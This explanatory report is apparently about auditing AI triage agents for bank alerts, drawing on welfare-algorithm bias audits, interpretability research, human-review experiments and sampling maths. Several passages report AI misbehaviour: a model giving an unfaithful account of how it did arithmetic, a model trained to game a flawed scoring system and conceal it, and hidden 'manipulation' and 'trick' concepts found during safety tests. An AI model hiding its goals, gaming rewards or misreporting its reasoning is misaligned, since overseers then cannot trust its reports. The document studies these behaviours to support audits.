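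Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the newsroom audited Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city provided code, documents and several versions of the model, which allowed the journalists to score an invented applicant. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run on its own computers. The city then returned totals for groups defined by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. These totals included how often the model had been right, which Rotterdam had withheld.

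The journalists had to trust the city's figures. They found no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some totals differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain.

For the first version of the model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were:

| Question | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
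| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of applicants who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of the applicants it flagged, what share did it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests a bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, so that each group would face the same burden of needless investigations. It couldn't equalise all four, because if applications from one group need investigation more often than those from another, reducing the gap on one measure increases it on another.

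None of the 15 features recorded nationality, so the gaps must have come from features that varied with it. The curves would show how assets or addresses affected a score, but not how often non-Dutch applicants had values that raised their scores.

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed it. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

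In 2023, the city ran a pilot with nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model was meant to reduce investigations but mostly increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the project that November, after spending about €500,000 of its own money and €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

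According to Lighthouse Reports, the model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could easily occur by chance. The city's project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate.

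Being able to read the model helped people question its features and try out cases, but the city and the journalists found the bias by counting mistakes in each group. Even a bank with a fully readable detector would have to count mistakes this way, and it would need reliable outcome data for the alerts it closed as well as those it escalated.

Counting wrongful flags also revealed bias in the procedure that Smart Check was meant to replace. Caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others, and Amsterdam returned to that procedure after the pilot.

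### Finding where a language model stores a fact

A bank that downloads a language model gets a file with billions of unlabelled weights. Inspecting individual neurons, the units that process these numbers, doesn't help much because each usually contributes to several unrelated tasks. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic describes its own model's methods as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

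Researchers therefore study the *activations*, the temporary numbers that a model calculates as it reads a particular prompt. In *activation patching*, they copy some of these numbers from one run to another. An auditor could use it on the café's file as follows:

1. Run the model on the file with $20,000 of declared cash. It favours escalation.
2. Run it on the same file with $60,000. It favours closing the alert. Save the activations.
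3. Run the first file again, but replace the activations at one word and one layer (stage of processing) with those saved from the second run.
4. Check the verdict. If the model now favours closing the alert, that location carried information about the declared cash that affected the verdict.
5. Repeat the test at other words and layers to follow the information through the model.

Changing the figure in the file would be enough to show that it affects the verdict. Patching can also show how it does so, for instance through a comparison with the deposits. But like other what-if tests, patching can't show the effect of a fact that nobody changed, such as the owner's nationality.

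Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more selective version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To test whether it had first identified the state, they suppressed the internal signals for Texas and inserted those for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

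This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. If the model had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", the explanation would have been true but incomplete.

### Mapping the steps to an answer

Patching works best when a researcher already has an idea of what to look for. Researchers can find candidates with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one word of output.

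The original model's neurons are too hard to interpret, so the researchers first train a substitute for them. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million units, called features (not the same as a detector's input features). Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. The researchers run the prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the answer. They remove the weak connections, label the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

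The resulting graph describes the substitute, which doesn't match the original exactly. The graph includes the mismatch as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. It also takes as given how the model moves information between words, a process called attention. So the researchers treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, as they did with Texas.

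Their graph for 36 + 59 shows a clear case of an unfaithful explanation. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other worked out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

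Lindsey and colleagues think this happens because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain from texts in which people describe their methods, but it developed its own method during training without anyone describing it. A triage model has probably read many accounts of how investigators recognise structuring, so it could write a similar account about the café regardless of what led to its verdict.

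The false account of the sum does little harm, because the auditor can add up the deposits herself. A medical example in the same paper is closer to an alert. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances. The graph showed that features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, had become active, although the condition was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems that the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

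If this worked for the café, an auditor could check whether the concept of structuring was active before the model wrote its verdict, and whether suppressing it changed the verdict. But the medical case had textbook symptoms and one obvious diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues found that other medical prompts produced more complicated graphs, in which many rules of thumb operated in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

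### How often this works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs explained only a small part of what the model did. The researchers chose the published examples from their successes.

The success rate for alerts could well be lower, because a bank's case file is much longer than a sentence about Dallas. Each graph also covers only one word of output. If the model reasons in writing before it answers "escalate", a graph for that word may point mostly to the model's own earlier sentences, and the auditor would need more graphs to explain those.

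The work is also slow. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours, and further tests take longer. At that rate, 200 sampled alerts would take 200 to 400 hours. With a success rate of a quarter, they would yield about 50 satisfying accounts. A bank could do this for a few disputed decisions or a recurring error, but not for routine checks.

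Like a written rationale, a graph that shows no problem is only weak evidence that there is none. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important part of the computation. An effect of the café owner's nationality could be hidden in the error nodes, in the attention or in the connections that the researchers removed.

The method did find a hidden influence in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to seek high scores from a flawed scoring system and to conceal this. The model would, for example, add an unrequested verse to a poem because its training text had described the scoring system as rewarding this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the scoring system's biases, and suppressing them cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. However, they knew about the hidden goal before they started,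 which an auditor usually wouldn't.

Anthropic's researchers were studying their company's own model, so independent checks matter. Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI.

### What a model could put into words

A newer technique is quicker to read because its output consists of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model's internal state makes it more likely to write, either next or later in the text. In slightly simplified form:

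word scores = softmax(W × J × h)

Here *h* is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at one word and one layer. *J* estimates how a small change in that state affects the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 varied prompts. *W* converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because of the averaging, the lens picks out ideas that the model could express in many situations, including ideas it never mentions in the current text.

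When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that weren't in the model's output. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In the café case, an auditor might see "suspicious" or "foreign" at the point where the model processes the owner's name. She would then have to suppress or swap that signal to find out whether it affected the verdict.

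Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the model's internal features lie outside the part the lens can read. When they suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This may help explain why written reasons leave things out. If a quick impression of the café forms outside the readable part, the model may be unable to report it, and a better prompt wouldn't help.

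The lens would miss such an impression too. It also works only for ideas that correspond to a single token, so it could miss a phrase such as "currency transaction report". Its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an imperfect tool that captures these representations only approximately.

### Who can get at the weights?

All these methods require access to the model's activations. A bank that rents a language model over the internet can only send and receive text, so only the provider can patch the model, draw a graph or apply the lens. Anthropic can examine Claude's activations as it reaches its verdict on the café, but neither the bank nor its examiner can repeat the work.

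The bank can still run what-if tests on thousands of files, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model, because the tests only require running the model.

A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can use the internal methods too. The free software *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs and lets users test them, but only for models that already have a trained substitute. For any other model, the bank would first have to train a substitute, which is a research project in itself. Neuronpedia also offers Jacobian lens results for some open models. Findings about one model don't carry over to another, so a bank can't vouch for the model it rents by studying a downloadable one.

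Amsterdam's arrangement suggests a compromise for rented models. An auditor could write tests for the provider to run on the actual model, then receive the results without seeing the weights. Lighthouse Reports thinks such remote access could become a template for auditing public-sector algorithms. The auditor would have to trust the provider's figures, as the journalists trusted the city's, but could include some tests whose answers she already knew.

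Even a bank that has the model's weights usually lacks the developer's training data. In Rotterdam, the training data showed how few young people the model had learned from.

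## Do explanations and human review catch wrong alerts?

Few banks can inspect the internals of their language model, so they rely on people to catch its mistakes. An analyst reads the rationale before accepting the model's verdict, and an auditor later rechecks some of the closed alerts. Researchers can measure how well this works by giving people cases with known answers, some with explanations and some without, and counting their mistakes.

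### Fraud analysts and feature scores

Two early experiments used the same three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed purchases for an online retailer. A model had already scored each purchase, and the analysts saw mainly those with inconclusive scores. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the purchase data, then added the model's score, and finally added a list of the six features that contributed most to the score, according to SHAP, LIME or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Half of the 1,300 purchases were fraudulent.

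In the retailer's real review queue, only about 15% of purchases were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment at that rate, with 500 purchases per condition. They let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they normally could. They also tested sham explanations, which listed random features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

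| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 | Revenue lost to errors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
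| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The 2022 times include a ten-minute penalty for each case that went to a senior analyst.

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though that gain could be due to chance. In 2022, the score made the same analysts both faster and more accurate, while real explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. Explanations made of random features did about as well as real ones. Still, the analysts were sure of their decision in 27% to 36% of cases with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

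Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every purchase in 2022 would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the actual analysts were under any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore relied on the revenue lost to wrong decisions, which didn't differ significantly between the score alone and any of the explanations. Both experiments had only three participants, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations.

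### Security analysts and written rationales

The closest test of a language model's rationales comes from Microsoft, which sells an agent that sorts emails that employees report as possible phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes the company's own trial, in which 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. A group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could open a file with a short rationale for each. Bono told this group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

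The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some. For example, he took malicious emails, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached a rationale written for a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue included one email that the agent appeared to have wrongly cleared and one that it appeared to have wrongly flagged. The table shows how often the analysts were right:

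| Type of email | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, rightly flagged by the agent | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, rightly cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 46% | 52% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | 54% | 83% |

A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect, but a wrong "not malicious" verdict raised the share of malicious emails that analysts missed from 17% to 46%. Missing a malicious email corresponds to closing the café alert when the owner is laundering money, which is the more worrying mistake for a bank.

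The trial doesn't show how much the rationale contributed, because no group saw the verdict without the rationale. The order of the emails may also have affected the results. Analysts with the agent reached the wrongly cleared email only after the emails the agent had flagged, whereas the control group could reach it at any point.

Bono also calculates that if people reviewed only the emails the agent flagged, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Under less favourable assumptions about the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails, they would find 3.1 times as many. About 83% of the gain came from skipping the emails the agent cleared, and the rest from its verdicts and rationales.

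Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 54% of the emails it had wrongly cleared, while the control group caught 83%. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking cleared emails because they tend to agree with the agent, but without a recheck nobody would catch any of these errors. The figures instead support having people recheck a sample of closures without seeing the agent's verdict or rationale.

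The style of an explanation may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence bar alone, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale. They took 16.7 seconds per alert with the short rationale and 21.2 seconds with the statement of what would have changed the verdict. Novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested no group without explanations, so the results can't show whether any of the four was better than none.

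Evidence on money laundering is more limited. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, a 2026 paper on *money mules* (people whose accounts pass on criminal money), evaluators rated written rationales for 20 alerts. The model with the best score for factual accuracy received 4.20 out of 5 on that measure but only 2.90 for completeness. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the study could not test whether a rationale would help a reviewer notice a false alert.

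### When explanations mislead and when they help

Experiments with the general public have measured the effect of an explanation separately from that of the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 US adults answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI system that was right half the time. Adding an explanation raised agreement with the system's correct answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Adding links to sources, which most participants never clicked, reduced agreement with wrong answers to 68% when there was no explanation, but to only 77% when there was one.

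Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans who live in Brazil at more than two-thirds, but its own population figures put it at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones. An analyst might similarly notice a problem if the café's rationale described $56,000 in deposits as normal for a business that declared $20,000. She would be less likely to notice it if the rationale left out the $20,000.

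Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science problems too hard for most of them to solve, with a model's answer to each. Participants accepted 54% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58% with arguments for the model's answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. Palod et al. conclude that only the two-sided version helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, but with 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, these gaps could easily be chance. Showing the model's full chain of thought was also an improvement, since it raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75% without increasing acceptance of wrong ones.

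*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result in favour of explanations. In the study, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test after being shown answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% of the questions right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5%. People corrected 47.5% of the model's errors when they saw explanations, compared with 27.5% when they did not. But explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with such puzzles, they made people more confident but no more accurate.

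One possible reason for the difference is that a law-school question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. If so, a rationale should help an analyst most when she can compare it with records in front of her, such as the café's six deposits. It should help less with a claim that a festival explains the takings, which she can't check from the file.

People may not look at the records even when they are available. In an eye-tracking experiment in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew participants' attention away from the nurse schedule they were supposed to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people who agreed with a model's verdict were less likely to notice flaws in its reasoning. A bank could therefore have analysts record their own view of the evidence before they see the agent's verdict. This takes longer,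 so it makes more sense for a sample of alerts than for all of them.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, identified supposed fraud by people claiming benefits and imposed penalties, in many cases without any staff involvement. It made decisions as a fully autonomous triage agent would, although it was not a language model.

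The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the review reversed 85%. The computer had started the other 22,589 cases but referred them to an investigator, and the review reversed 44%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an earlier review of some of the cases had found 93% of the findings wrong. The agency stopped issuing computer-decided fraud findings in August 2015 and later began refunding more than $20.8 million.

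Investigators may have received different cases, so the difference between 85% and 44% doesn't prove that they halved the error rate. But a reversal rate of 44% shows that a legal duty to involve a person would not have been enough.

By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed about half of the staff-assisted cases. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that 72% of the reversals so far occurred because the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging would assign $500 to every week, so the person would appear to have worked while claiming. An investigator who checked the division would find it correct, because the error was in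 assuming that the wages were earned evenly across the quarter.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The café alert also depends on intent.

Some people accused through MiDAS appealed, but appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud findings from those years. Nobody appeals a wrongly closed money-laundering alert, so a bank has to look for these mistakes itself.

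### What a random sample can find

Reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts can catch wrong closures if they are common enough to turn up in the sample. If Michigan had rechecked 20 random computer-decided cases, it would have found about 17 wrong. Wrong closures of bank alerts may be far rarer.

Suppose that 200 of a million alerts deserve escalation and the agent wrongly closes 100 of them. It has missed half of the real cases, but only about one closure in 10,000 is wrong. A random sample of 300 closures will contain 0.03 wrong ones on average. In general, if *p* is the share of closures that are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is:

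(1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.0001 and *n* = 300, the chance is 97%. An agent that closed all 200 real cases would still have a 94% chance of passing the same test.

If an auditor rechecks 300 closures and finds none wrong, the error rate *p* could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit comes from solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. It would allow 10,000 wrong closures per million, 50 times the number of alerts that deserved escalation. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 100 wrong closures, she would have to recheck about 30,000 alerts. At five to ten minutes each, this would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, and a quick check might still miss the mistake.

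If she wrongly objects to 1% of correct closures, she will make about three false findings in a sample of 300, compared with an average of 0.03 real ones. Any closure she disputes therefore needs a full investigation before it counts as the agent's mistake.

The same sample works much better for finding common faults in the agent's reasons. If 2% of closures rely on a faulty field for declared income, 300 random files will include about six of them, and the chance of including none is about 0.2%. Most of those closures may still be correct, because most alerts are harmless.

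### Targeted samples and planted alerts

An auditor can improve her chances of finding a wrong closure by sampling those that are more likely to be wrong. These might include alerts with high detector scores, cases where repeated runs disagree, files with missing records, and customers the police later asked about. Suppose these make up 10,000 of the million closures but contain 60 of the 100 wrong ones. A random sample of 300 from this group would contain 1.8 wrong closures on average and have an 84% chance of including at least one.

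Targeting can't find mistakes that nobody thought to target, such as closing an alert on a well-disguised scheme that had a low score and a complete file. The error rate in the targeted group also doesn't apply to other closures, so the auditor still needs a random sample of the rest.

A bank can also plant test alerts with known answers among the real ones, as Bono did with altered verdicts. It could copy past laundering cases, change the names and amounts, and send 100 of them to the agent. If the agent closed 50, the bank would know that the agent missed roughly 40% to 60% of cases like these. In the earlier example, the bank would have to reinvestigate about half a million alerts to find 50 wrong closures by random sampling.

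The bank should also plant harmless alerts, because otherwise an agent could pass by escalating everything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports a test in which a cybersecurity agent missed 14 of 475 real threats (about 3%) and raised a false alarm in 85 of 319 harmless cases (about 27%). If an agent with those rates handled a million alerts, 200 of them real, it would catch about 194 of the real ones and escalate about 266,000 harmless ones.

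Planted alerts should make the agent look for evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a system starts with one security alert and has to search a live database for further evidence. A bank could do the same by planting an entire false customer, including a second account that the agent has to find. If the bank also plants the transactions and lets the detector raise the alert, it tests the detector as well. The bank must remove the false customer before anyone files a SAR.

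These tests show only how the agent handles schemes the bank already knows about. Copies of past cases may be easier than the cases everybody missed, because somebody caught the originals. An agent or analyst may also treat planted alerts differently if the alerts share a telltale detail, such as unusually tidy records.

A bank can also use planted alerts to test its analysts, by attaching a wrong verdict and a convincing rationale. Analysts would then get feedback on their mistakes, which they rarely get from closed alerts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants received feedback over four introductory rounds with an unhelpful AI assistant. The assistant persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first round and 35% in the fourth. In a final test, where participants were less confident of their own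 answers, it still persuaded 61%. Feedback may therefore help least with borderline alerts, where analysts depend most on the agent.

### Checking outcomes and checking reasons

Planted alerts and reinvestigations check *outcomes*, meaning whether the agent reached the right disposition. An auditor can also check *reasons*, by comparing the statements in a rationale with the records and asking whether they justify the conclusion. Each method finds faults that the other misses:

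| Fault | Checking outcomes | Checking reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closes a real laundering case, and every fact it states is true | Finds it, if the case is in the sample | May miss it, because the argument looks sound |
| The agent uses an outdated income figure but reaches the right disposition | Misses it | Finds it, if the auditor checks the date |
| The owner's nationality affects the verdict but not the rationale | Can find it by comparing groups or changing the nationality | Misses it |
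| The agent never finds the owner's second account | Finds it only through a fresh search | Misses it, if the auditor reads only the file |
| A false assumption affects thousands of cases, as in Michigan | Shows that many dispositions are wrong | Can show why |

Outcome checks work even if the rationale is unfaithful, because the auditor doesn't rely on it. For example, counting wrongful flags by group revealed the bias in Amsterdam's pilot. But outcome checks require somebody to know the right answer, and even a full investigation may not establish what the café's owner intended. In that case, the bank can only test whether the agent escalates the cases that experienced investigators would, and that test would reproduce any mistakes the investigators share.

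Checking the reasons given for a decision doesn't require knowing whether the owner is guilty. Software can check the facts for all million alerts, leaving people to judge the assumptions. If a check finds that the agent closed an alert correctly but relied on an outdated income figure, the bank should still correct the figure, because it could lead the agent to close the next alert wrongly.
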